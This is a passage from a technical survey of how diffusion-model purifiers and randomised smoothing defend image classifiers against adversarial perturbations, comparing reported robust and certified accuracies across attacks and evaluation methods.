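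1. Choose a time t* and add the corresponding amount of noise to the input in one go.
2. Run the reverse process from t* back to 0.
3. Give the result to the base classifier.

This needs no search for a code, unlike Defense-GAN, and no training on attacked images.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise steadily reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between attacked and clean images. Noise has the same effect on any two distributions, including photographs of cats and photographs of dogs, so the defence works only if the noise hides the attack before it hides the subject. For two images a distance d apart, the divergence after adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is d²/(2σ²), so a difference ten times as large as the attack produces a hundred times the divergence at every noise level.

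They also bounded the distance between the purified image and the clean original by the full size of the attack plus terms that grow with t*. This bound limits the damage that purification can do but doesn't show that purification removes any of the attack.

### A soft projection

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, worked out what the reverse process returns when it starts from √α · x, the scaled input with no noise added. In training, a clean image u produces noisy pictures scattered around √α · u with variance 1 − α. The density with which u produces the particular picture √α · x is therefore proportional to exp(−‖√α · x − √α · u‖² / (2(1 − α))). Bayes' rule multiplies this by p(u), the density of u in the clean data:

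chance of output u given input x ∝ p(u) · exp(−α‖u − x‖² / (2(1 − α))).

The factor p(u) is zero outside the support, so an exact reverse process returns only in-distribution images, as the ideal preprocessor does. The exponential gives more weight to images close to the input. The formula therefore balances density and distance, whereas PixelDefend optimises only density and Defense-GAN only distance. This makes the reverse process a soft projection, which usually returns a nearby probable image but not always the closest one.

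The earlier example of a cat at 0 and a dog at 1 on a line shows the effect of the noise level. Suppose the attacker has moved the cat to 0.4:

| σ | α | Chance of returning the cat if half the data are cats | Chance if a tenth of the data are cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 99.995% | 99.96% |
| 0.3 | 0.917 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 52% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

As the noise level approaches zero, the output approaches the point of the data distribution's support closest to the input, however rare that point is. With a lot of noise, the probability of each output approaches its frequency in the data, so the output is a random sample unrelated to the input.

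At intermediate noise levels, rare inputs are the most likely to be pulled to the wrong class. Xiao and colleagues derived the region in which the most probable output has the right class. On the line, if a tenth of the data are cats, the region for cats ends at 0.5 − 2.2σ² instead of at the halfway point. That puts the boundary at 0.30 when σ = 0.3. When σ = 0.5, the boundary is below zero, so the most probable output is a dog even if the input is an unaltered cat.

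DiffPure also adds noise in step 1, so the formula applies to x + σε rather than x. At σ = 0.1, this noise moves the attacked cat past the halfway point about 16% of the time. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, DiffPure would therefore return the cat in about 84% of runs, compared with 99.995% without the noise.

### What survives along the manifold

Suppose the data are points in a plane that follow a bell curve in each direction, with variance 1 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. They form a thin horizontal streak, a fuzzy version of a one-dimensional manifold. Let the noise have variance 0.05. The best denoiser, in the sense of squared error, multiplies each coordinate by the data variance divided by the sum of the data and noise variances:

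- horizontally: 1 / (1 + 0.05) = 0.952
- vertically: 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 0.167

The denoiser keeps about 95% of a horizontal perturbation and about 17% of a vertical one. If an attacker moves a point by 0.2, a horizontal move shrinks to 0.190 and a vertical move to 0.033. Exact projection onto the horizontal axis would keep the full horizontal move and remove the vertical one.

An attacker who knows about the denoiser will therefore use the whole perturbation budget horizontally, along the data. Adding more noise is a poor defence, because the noise variance of 1 needed to remove half of a horizontal perturbation also removes half of the real horizontal differences between clean inputs. Even at the original noise level, clean inputs lose 83% of their vertical variation, which may include details that the classifier uses.

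The full DiffPure procedure adds randomness, so in this example its output varies horizontally from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 0.30. That is more than the 0.190 that remains of the attack, but the randomness averages out over many runs while the attack's effect doesn't, which makes EOT a natural attack on such a defence. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) similarly describes real purifiers as shrinking the attacked image's distance to the purified version of the clean image, which may differ from the clean image.

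### Choosing t*

The noise has to be strong enough to cover the attack and weak enough to leave the subject recognisable. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 against ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255. The standard noise schedule then gives an α of about 0.90 and noise with a standard deviation of about 43/255 per value on the 0-to-1 colour scale, more than five times the attacker's limit. They used t* = 0.075 against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5.

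Clean accuracy falls as t* rises. For one Wide ResNet, it was 91.03% at t* = 0.075 and 89.02% at t* = 0.1. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with t* = 0.15 classified 67.79% of clean images correctly, compared with 76.1% for the undefended ResNet-50 that Dubey and colleagues used. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose and then fell as t* increased.

A larger t* reduces clean accuracy less when the task needs less detail. For a classifier that only had to detect glasses on a person, Nie and colleagues raised t* to 0.4 and then 0.5, and clean accuracy fell only from 93.87% to 93.77%. A larger t* also makes purification slower because the reverse process has more steps. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use.

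### Denoising as approximate projection

Permenter and Yuan (2023), in *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective*, define when a denoiser counts as an approximate projection onto the data. The distance from its output to the data point closest to the input must be at most a fixed fraction η of the input's distance from the data. This has to hold only when the noise level matches that distance. Noise with standard deviation σ in each of n values has a length of about σ√n, so the input should be roughly that far from the data.

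When there is little noise, denoising an input is nearly the same as projecting it onto the data manifold, because the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space. If the manifold has d dimensions out of n, only about d/n of the noise's squared length lies along it, so the denoised and projected points differ by roughly √(d/n) of the input's distance from the manifold. For a CIFAR-10 class with 20 dimensions out of 3,072, that is about 8%. When there is a lot of noise, the input is so far away that all the data lie in almost the same direction, and any average of the data is a good enough target.

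The approximation can fail between these extremes. For a finite set of examples, the ideal denoiser returns an average that weights each example u in proportion to exp(−‖u − x‖²/2σ²). Halfway between two examples, it returns their average, whereas projection would choose one of them. Permenter and Yuan computed the ideal denoiser for CIFAR-10 and found small errors at the points that 10,000 ordinary sampling runs visited, but an attacker can look for points that ordinary sampling never visits.

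The small-noise argument also relies on the change being random, but an attacker can choose one of the few directions that run along the manifold.

Permenter and Yuan also showed that, when the projection onto the data is exact, a common reverse process that adds no fresh noise is gradient descent on half the squared distance to the data. If a step lowers the noise level by 20%, it moves the input 20% of the way to the closest data point. This result doesn't carry over directly to DiffPure, which adds fresh noise at every step. Nie and colleagues found that a version without that noise was much less robust.

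*Denoising as Projection* (2026) uses a denoiser as an approximate projection to solve optimisation problems whose solutions must stay close to the data. It compares denoising with exact projection onto flat sets, convex sets and smooth surfaces. It leaves a full treatment of errors in the learned score to future work, and an attacker could exploit those errors.

### A defence with a proof

Randomised smoothing can guarantee that no change below a certain ℓ2 size will alter a system's answer. The system makes many noisy copies of the input, classifies each one and returns the most common class. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that if this class has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than

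R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The attacker can only shift the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the region that the classifier labels "cat" ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 90% of the cloud is on the cat side, the boundary is 1.28σ from the centre, so any smaller shift leaves more than half of the cloud on that side. With σ = 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.64.

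Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, so Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, put a diffusion model in front of one:

1. Add noise with standard deviation σ to the input.
2. Find the time at which (1 − α)/α = σ², scale the noisy picture by √α and run the denoiser once.
3. Classify the denoised picture.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times for an ImageNet picture, or 100,000 times for a CIFAR-10 picture, and use the counts to find a value that p almost certainly exceeds.

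At the speed they report for CIFAR-10, 825 pictures per second on one graphics processor, a certificate for one picture takes about two minutes.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee out to the stated radius. Unlike robust accuracy measured with attacks, which is an upper bound, it is a lower bound that covers every attack within the radius. For 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the results were:

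| σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

The classifier alone had a clean accuracy of 88.6%. The zeros come from the limited number of samples. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, they show only that p is at least about 0.9993 at the usual 99.9% confidence, which caps the radius at about 3.2σ.

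These radii are small for pictures with 150,528 colour values. Even a radius of 1.5 doesn't cover turning one pixel from black to white. The certificates also cover only changes with a small ℓ2 norm, so they offer little protection against patch attacks.

### Why the denoiser need not be a projection

The theorem treats the denoiser and classifier as a single function and holds whatever that function does. If the denoiser turned every picture into a toaster, the system would always output "toaster", and the theorem would guarantee that no attack could change this. Certified accuracy would be very low, because the output would usually be wrong. A better denoiser increases the number of pictures that get a correct, certified output.

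Carlini and colleagues' comparison of denoising methods is also evidence against aiming for realism. One denoising step gives a blurry picture because it returns an average of many possible images. The full random reverse process gives sharper, more realistic pictures, but it invents details and sometimes changes the subject of the image. Standard classifiers were less accurate on these pictures than on the blurry ones, even though the sharper pictures looked more in-distribution.

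The randomness may do more harm than the number of steps. A multi-step method that adds no fresh noise raised a Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with σ = 1 noise from 35.8% to 53.8%.

### Better certificates since 2022

DensePure keeps the random reverse process but runs it several times on each noisy picture and takes a majority vote. Xiao and colleagues reported that this improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by 7% on average.

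Other work adapts the classifier to the denoiser's mistakes. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) showed that denoised images drift further from the originals as the noise level σ increases, with the drift equal to σ times the difference between the true and predicted noise. They searched for noise that made the denoised images especially confusing to the classifier, then trained the classifier on those images. Certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1, 56% at 1.5, 40% at 2 and 29% at 3. These are among the best figures so far, but they come from only 100 images, so each could easily be off by four or five points.

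Training on every denoised picture can backfire because some no longer show the original subject. In *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained only on denoised pictures that the classifier still classified correctly. Updating 1% of the classifier's parameters raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

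A single noise level σ can't suit both small and large radii. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image. The guarantee holds only within the radius where both the choice of σ and the classification are certain to stay the same. On ImageNet, this system's certified accuracy was 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1, 33.6% at 1.5 and 17.0% at 2. In the same tests, an unmodified system with σ fixed at 0.5 did slightly better at the three smaller radii, with 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%, but certified nothing at 2.

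*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to a multi-step denoising process that the input guides throughout. It uses tools from differential privacy to account for how much each step can reveal about the input, and reports higher certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

A diffusion model can also classify pictures itself, instead of cleaning them for a separate classifier. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) have the model denoise a picture given each class label in turn (cat, dog and so on), and choose the label that gives the smallest error. This resembles Schott and colleagues' use of one VAE per digit. On 512 CIFAR-10 pictures, the method certified 82.2% at radius 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75, compared with 79.3%, 65.5% and 49.5% for the best of Carlini and colleagues'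 versions. Each certificate takes about a billion runs of the network.

Computation time remains a problem for the whole approach. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) found that diffusion-based systems still had higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than its own method, but were 9 to 12 times slower. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that smoothing certificates can be wrong, typically with a probability of up to 0.1%, and that lowering this probability takes even more samples.

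The certified radii also fall short of the perturbation sizes that most attack studies use. On CIFAR-10, a certificate must have an ℓ2 radius of about 1.74 to cover every ℓ∞ change of up to 8/255. Sun and colleagues' system certified 8.83% of the images at a radius of 1.75.

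## Do diffusion purifiers project, and how robust are they under strong attack?

Diffusion purifiers do not return the nearest in-distribution input, and they are much less robust than early tests suggested. Nie and colleagues reported that their defence, DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it, had 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Attacks with better gradients have since reduced that to between 42% and 48%. It falls to about 17% if one failure in repeated runs counts as a successful attack, or if the attacker knows the random noise in advance.

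### Does purification restore the original image?

Nie and colleagues described DiffPure as recovering clean images from attacked ones. Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei tested this idea in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. They attacked CIFAR-10 images, purified them in three ways, and measured the average ℓ2 distance to the original before and after. The last column gives the largest average distance that exact projection could produce:

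| Purifier | Before | After | Limit for exact projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it with fresh noise at every step, as DiffPure does | 1.08 | 3.64 | 2.15 |
| Runs only the removal process | 1.15 | 3.08 | 2.30 |
| Removes noise without adding fresh noise | 1.08 | 2.81 | 2.16 |

All three purifiers moved the images further from the originals. The same happened on ImageNet, with other attacks, and with random changes instead of attacks. The images also looked less like the originals. For the first purifier, a standard measure of visual similarity, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.965 to 0.796.

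A larger distance shows that these purifiers don't recover the original. Even an exact projection could increase the distance, though, because the original may not be the in-distribution image closest to the attacked one. If the original is in-distribution, projection can at most double the distance, by the 2ε argument. The measured averages are well above the resulting limits, so these purifiers often return something other than the closest in-distribution image.

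This does not mean that the purifiers malfunctioned, since even a perfect diffusion model would generate new details to replace those hidden by the noise. A large pixel distance also does not show whether a purifier is robust, because a purified picture of a dog can differ from the original in thousands of pixels and still show a dog.

Yuezhang and Wei also compared whole sets of images, using statistics of the features a neural network extracts from them. Purification made the attacked set more similar to the clean set. But across purifiers and noise levels, greater similarity did not reliably come with higher robust accuracy, so moving images toward the data distribution can't fully explain the protection.

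### Compression toward an anchor point

Yuezhang and Wei's proposed explanation depends on separating the effect of the attack from the effect of the purifier's own noise. They purified many slightly altered copies of an image, which lay about 1.00 from their centre in ℓ2 distance. The outputs spread out to a distance of 3.28 when each run used different noise, but shrank to within 0.24 of their centre when every run used the same noise. They estimate that the purifier's noise caused about 170 times as much variation in the output as the changes to the input.

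When the noise is fixed, the purifier's outputs cluster around the purified version of the clean image, which Yuezhang and Wei call the anchor point. The anchor point differs from the clean image and changes with each new draw of noise. So the purifier moves an image a long way, but with the same noise it moves an attacked image and its original to almost the same place.

They measure this effect with the compression rate, which is the share of a change that survives purification:

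CR = ‖f(x+δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖,

where f uses the same noise both times and f(x) is the anchor point. A rate of 0.231 means that about 23% of the change remains. An attack with a budget of 8/255 then affects the classifier roughly as a budget of 1.8/255 would without a purifier, but starting from the anchor point. To predict robust accuracy, Yuezhang and Wei found the smallest change that fools the classifier at each anchor point and counted how many of these changes were larger than the compressed budget. They then ran PGD with the same fixed noise in the attack and the test:

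| Purifier | Average compression rate | Predicted robust accuracy | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds noise, then removes it with fresh noise | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Runs only the removal process | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Removes noise without adding fresh noise | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The predictions are fairly close, given that they need no gradients through the purifier. Two of the three are too high, perhaps because the compression rate is an average over random changes, while an attacker looks for changes that the purifier compresses less. More noise gives stronger compression. For the first purifier, raising the number of noise steps from 10 to 150 lowered the rate from 0.552 to 0.201 and raised robust accuracy with fixed noise from 0.1% to 35.3%.

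In their mathematical analysis, most of the compression occurs in directions that lead off the data manifold, while changes along it mostly survive, as in the earlier example of data in a thin horizontal streak. In this respect the purifiers behave like a projection, although around a displaced point.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They made small random changes to an image and recorded how each part of the purified output responded. Many parts consistently moved in one direction, whether the input there had gone up or down. The purifiers had suppressed the changes without restoring the original image.

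### Better gradients for the attacker

DiffPure is hard to attack because it runs a large network about a hundred times on each CIFAR-10 image. Computing a gradient in the ordinary way means storing the intermediate results of every run, which takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backwards in time and needs little storage. The resulting gradient is exact in theory, but in practice how close it comes depends on the numerical solver. With these gradients, AutoAttack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 70.64%.

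*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so that ordinary gradients fit in memory. The attacker builds the attack on this shorter process, and the full defence then purifies the result. The attack took 200 PGD steps, averaging gradients over 20 random runs at each step (EOT). On 512 images, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 46.84% under this attack and 74.38% under the same kind of attack with adjoint gradients.

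Accuracy also depended on the type of attack. With surrogate gradients, it was 63.60% under AutoAttack, almost 17 points higher than under PGD with EOT. Under BPDA, it was 81.45%. Wang and colleagues later showed that BPDA's identity approximation works badly here because diffusion purifiers change even clean images substantially, unlike blurring or JPEG compression.

Other defences fell further in Lee and Kim's tests. Robust accuracy for GDMP, a diffusion purifier that refers back to the input at every step, dropped from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. Accuracy for DISCO, a purifier that does not use diffusion, dropped from 47.18% to zero.

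Later attacks avoid the approximation by storing only the image after each step and recomputing everything else, one step at a time, as they work backwards to find the gradient. Du, Hill and Cai (2026) used this method in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* to bring DiffPure down to 41.76% with PGD and 42.75% with the version of PGD that AutoAttack uses. An evaluation by Xiao Li and colleagues in 2024 had given 45.83%.

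Exact gradients are easy to get wrong. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found several errors in earlier code. In one, rounding made the recomputed steps run at slightly different times from the original ones. On a test image with DiffPure's normal settings, the resulting error was as large as the correct gradient. In another, the code for attacking purifiers such as GDMP ignored the input's effect on later steps. Averaging over too few random runs also made the gradients noisy, and the noise kept falling up to about 64 runs.

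After correcting these errors, Kassis and colleagues needed only ten AutoAttack steps to reduce DiffPure's robust accuracy to 48.05%, compared with 62.11% in an earlier exact-gradient evaluation by Yiming Liu and colleagues. The correction made a larger difference for MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its designers had reported 92.67% robust accuracy. Under the corrected attack, accuracy was 25.78% with a majority vote of 128 purifications, and every purification gave the right answer in only 2.73% of cases.

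### What counts as a successful attack?

DiffPure draws new noise each time it runs, so it may classify the same attacked image correctly once and wrongly the next time. Suppose that it gets an image right in 90% of runs. The image passes a single-run test 90% of the time, but it passes a test that requires ten correct runs only 35% of the time. A majority vote of ten runs is almost always right. The published figures for DiffPure therefore measure different things:

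| Evaluation | Gradients | When an image counts as correct | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | One run is correct | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | One run is correct | 46.84% |
| Xiao Li and colleagues | Exact | One run is correct | 45.83% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | One run is correct | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | The average of 50 runs is correct | 41.76% |
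| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | Most of ten runs are correct | 39.45% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, corrected | All ten runs are correct at every step of the attack | 17.19% |
| Yiming Liu and colleagues | Exact | One run is correct, with noise known to the attacker | 16.8% |

The tests also differ in their classifiers, images and numbers of attack steps, so gaps of a few points mean little. Still, better attacks lowered scores by more than 20 points even when the tests counted success the same way, and the much lower scores near 17% appeared only with a stricter count or a better-informed attacker.

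The 17.19% comes from a strict test. The attack can run for 100 steps, and the test checks ten purifications at each step and stops the first time the defence fails. An attacker therefore has up to a thousand chances to get a favourable draw of noise, and an image that succeeds once may fail on the next attempt. Du and colleagues warn that counting success this way can overstate an attack's strength.

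Du and colleagues illustrated the problem with DiffAttack, a 2023 attack that also tries to disturb the intermediate images inside the purifier. Its designers had reported that it reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. Du and colleagues purified each finished attack image 50 times and averaged the answers, and accuracy was 61.57%. Single-run results were unstable even for their own attack, with accuracy ranging from 48.33% to 58.33% across three trials on the same 60 images.

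According to Kassis and colleagues, DiffHammer, an attack from 2024, assumes that only some of the purifier's random paths are vulnerable and concentrates on those. Using corrected gradients, they ran DiffHammer, DiffAttack and the standard attack. Against DiffPure with a majority vote, robust accuracy was 39.45% under the standard attack and DiffAttack, and 38.28% under DiffHammer, a difference of three images out of 256. Against GDMP, DiffHammer did clearly worse than the standard attack. Better gradients thus made most of the special techniques unnecessary.

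But under the stricter count, DiffHammer reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 10.16%, compared with 17.19% for the standard attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute differences in this range to chance, but this gap is 18 of 256 images, which chance alone would seldom produce. DiffHammer may be better at finding images that fail occasionally, even if it is no better at finding ones that fail most of the time.

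### Should the attacker know the noise?

The 16.8% in the table comes from a test in which the attacker knows exactly which noise the purifier will use. Yuezhang and Wei tested their own system, which uses a similar purifier, in the same way on CIFAR-10. Under an ordinary PGD attack, its accuracy was 71.9% when the noise changed between runs and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. On ImageNet, under a BPDA attack with a budget of 4/255, accuracy was 63.7% with changing noise and 29.5% with fixed noise.

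They conclude that most of the reported robustness came from misdirected attacks. EOT looks for a change to the input that works on average over many draws of noise, but the test uses a single draw. EOT's change correlated at only 0.17 with the best change for the noise in the test, and changes built for two different draws correlated at only 0.08.

Yuezhang and Wei tested how much a perturbation's direction matters on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier. They gradually rotated a random perturbation toward the direction PGD had found, keeping its size fixed. For most images, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly. Successful perturbations therefore seem to cluster tightly around the best direction, and an attack aimed at the wrong draw of the purifier's noise usually misses that cluster.

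Defenders can reasonably reply that the purifier normally draws fresh noise after the attacker submits the image, so the attacker cannot target a particular draw. The attacker's goal should then be to average over the possible draws, and a low correlation with an attack that knows the noise does not show that EOT has failed. Athalye and colleagues also assumed in their 2018 attacks that the attacker cannot know the draw in advance.

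The 23.7% is best read as the protection that remains if the noise provides none. It would be realistic for a system that reused the same noise, or whose noise an attacker could predict. The 71.9% with changing noise is higher both because unpredictable noise helps and because the attack was weak. Adding EOT lowered it to 59.3%, so the weak attack accounted for at least part of the gap. Du and colleagues later reduced a related purifier to 35.48%, which suggests that better attacks would narrow the gap further.

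Unpredictable noise also protects less if attackers can try again. An image that fools the purifier in 10% of runs has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. A login system can block someone after a few failures, but Kassis and colleagues point out that spam and phishing filters often cannot, because the sender can resubmit. An attacker with a copy of the defence can also test images privately and submit only the one that works most often.

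A majority vote over several runs makes retries less useful to an attacker, because a rare wrong run no longer changes the answer. Under Kassis and colleagues' corrected attack, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 39.45% with a vote over ten runs, more than twice its accuracy when all ten runs had to be correct. Voting over ten runs also takes ten times as much computation per image.

But voting cannot undo an attack that works in most runs. When Du and colleagues averaged 50 runs instead of using one, clean accuracy rose from 88.82% to 93.33%, while robust accuracy fell slightly, from 43.53% to 41.76%. Averaging made the system more likely to give its usual answer for each image, even when that answer was wrong. Against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, the usual answer was correct for more images, and averaging raised robust accuracy from 70.00% to 77.65%.

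### Does the attack act on the diffusion model?

Kassis and colleagues also argue against purification on theoretical grounds. They say an attack with correct gradients targets the score model, the network that guides noise removal, instead of the classifier. According to their theorem, the attacker in effect optimises the score model's weights so that the purifier produces images the classifier gets wrong.

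The proof expresses the chance of a wrong answer as a sum over the purifier's possible outputs, where each term is the output's probability multiplied by the chance that the classifier mislabels it. Altering the input changes the probability of each output but not how the classifier labels it. The proof then shows that averaging ordinary gradients over many random runs estimates how the whole sum changes.

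The theorem is little more than the chain rule extended to a random function. The attacker changes only the network's input, not its weights, although the theorem's notation makes the weights depend on the input. If we hold the noise fixed and follow how each output moves, we can write the same gradient in a form that also passes through the classifier, so the theorem can't show whether the purifier or the classifier is at fault. It also doesn't establish how much an attacker can achieve within a given budget.

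The argument would apply even to a perfect diffusion model. In the earlier example, a cat is at 0 and a dog is at 1 on a line, with equal numbers of each and a noise level of σ = 0.3. An exact reverse process that starts from the unaltered cat returns the dog in about 0.4% of runs. If the attacker moves the cat to 0.4, this rises to 25%. The attacker has shifted the distribution of outputs, as the theorem describes, even though the score model is exact, every output is in-distribution and the classifier may be perfect.

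The theorem shows that an attack can change how a purifier behaves, as well as evade it. But the evidence that DiffPure is weak comes from the experiments.

### Smooth changes and hidden purifiers

DiffPure's noise hides fine patterns better than broad ones, because it is independent from pixel to pixel and largely cancels out when averaged over an area. On CIFAR-10, averaging over a block of 256 pixels reduces the noise's standard deviation from about 43/255 to about 2.7/255, so an attacker's uniform shift of 8/255 across that block would stand out clearly.

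Kassis and colleagues built an attack that exploits this with broad, smooth changes to an image. It limits the changes by a measure of how similar two images look to people, instead of an ℓ∞ budget. The attack reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to at most 3.13% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 runs, and to zero on ImageNet. Accuracy was still only 0.78% with an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure. These figures aren't comparable with the 8/255 results, because individual pixels may change by more than 8/255, but they show that an amount of noise chosen for one kind of attack may be too small for another.

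One possible response is to hide the purifier from attackers. Kassis and colleagues suggest that future purifiers could use a private random process. Wang and colleagues tested how much secrecy would help by computing attacks on a simple diffusion purifier with three noise-removal steps, then trying the same attacked images on eight other purifiers. The images came from an ImageNet-style collection, the ℓ∞ budget was 4/255, and every system used the same classifier, which the attacker knew.

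| Target | Attack that ignores purifiers | Attack built on the simple diffusion purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 63.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 80.8% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 58.0% |
| SSNI | 6.2% | 91.2% |

The percentages are attack success rates, so higher is worse for the defence. The last three targets are diffusion purifiers published in 2024 and 2025. Attacks built on an averaging filter transferred poorly, fooling DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. An attacker therefore needs a reasonably strong purifier to practise on, but not the same one as the defender. Because the two don't have to match, choosing at random among several purifiers would probably add little protection.

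The attack took about 2.3 minutes per image. Attacking a purifier through its exact gradients can be far slower: Du and colleagues report that 100 steps can take several days. But this slowness offers little protection if an attack computed on a faster approximation of the purifier transfers to the real one. However, all these systems shared a classifier, and the success rates could be lower against a defender whose classifier is also secret.

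### Purifiers since 2025

Recent purifiers try to gain robustness by adding more noise, changing what the purifier optimises, or training it together with a classifier. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) adds more noise than DiffPure, both before and during denoising. A correction keeps the output between a minimum and a maximum distance from the original picture to stop it from drifting to another class.

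This is almost the opposite of clamping to the nearest point. Nguyen and colleagues argue that attacked images lie close to the classifier's decision boundary, and that much of their immediate neighbourhood therefore belongs to the wrong class. A more distant output may be safer in practice, but the 2ε guarantee no longer holds.

NADD reached 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, about two points above the previous best purifier in the comparison. It took 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 4.13 for DiffPure and 46.98 for Lee and Kim's eight-run purifier. This accuracy may be overstated, because AutoAttack was much weaker than PGD with EOT when Lee and Kim tried both on DiffPure. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the extra noise helps by misleading attackers who rely on estimates from the diffusion model. They say the defence does not depend on obscured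 gradients, but a stronger attack that averages gradients over many runs would test that better.

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a network trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. An attack disrupts how the network relates the parts to each other, which makes its reconstructions much worse. The defence therefore alters the input in small steps until the network can reconstruct it better, with a limit on the total change, much as PixelDefend did.

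The best version of AMRM-Pure, which uses a diffusion model for reconstruction, had 50.57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD with EOT. Fine-tuning it with the classifier's loss raised this to 62.13%, with a clean accuracy of 93.11%. In the same comparison, DiffPure had 42.20% robust accuracy and the best competing purifier had 55.76%. Much of the gain over DiffPure thus came from training the purifier to help the classifier, which goes beyond moving inputs toward the data.

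A purifier's training data also limits what it can protect. Du and colleagues replaced the model in one CIFAR-10 purifier with models trained on other datasets. A model trained on CINIC-10, which combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet images, gave 37.89% robust accuracy, slightly more than the 35.48% from training on CIFAR-10 alone. A model trained on photographs of food gave only 7.65%. Its clean accuracy was still 82.75%, so a test on unattacked images would have revealed much less of the mismatch.

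### Comparison with adversarial training

Dou and colleagues report that AMRM-Pure beats adversarial training, but that result depends on which attack they use. AutoAttack is a strong test of an adversarially trained network, which makes no random choices. Against randomised purifiers it is often weaker than PGD with EOT, so the fairer comparison uses the lower figure for AMRM-Pure:

| Dataset | AMRM-Pure, AutoAttack | AMRM-Pure, PGD with EOT | Best adversarially trained network in the comparison, AutoAttack |
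|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.83% | 62.13% | 63.35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40.13% | 29.91% | 35.65% |
| SVHN | 66.12% | 55.90% | 61.85% |

On this basis adversarial training leads on all three datasets, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. The adversarially trained networks learned from a million extra images, which AMRM-Pure did not use. But those networks date from 2023 or earlier. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained a larger network that reached about 74% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, well above any result for a purifier under PGD with EOT.

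AMRM-Pure does have higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 than the 2023 network, 93.11% against 91.12%. Purifiers can also protect an existing classifier without retraining it, although AMRM-Pure gives up part of this advantage by fine-tuning with a classifier's loss. But purifiers slow every prediction. The best version of AMRM-Pure took about 30 seconds for a batch of 32 CIFAR-10 images, more than twice as long as DiffPure.

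Nguyen and colleagues present NADD's 44.23% on ImageNet as a record for both purification and adversarial training, but results from Wang and colleagues make that doubtful. They attacked four adversarially trained classifiers directly, at the same 4/255 budget, and succeeded on 14.2% to 42.0% of the images the classifiers had originally got right. Those attacks took only ten steps, so stronger ones would succeed more often. But the attacks that Wang and colleagues transferred to purifiers, which used no information about the purifier under attack, succeeded on 58.0% to 96.2% of such images.

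## Does the idea work for audio, web pages and text?

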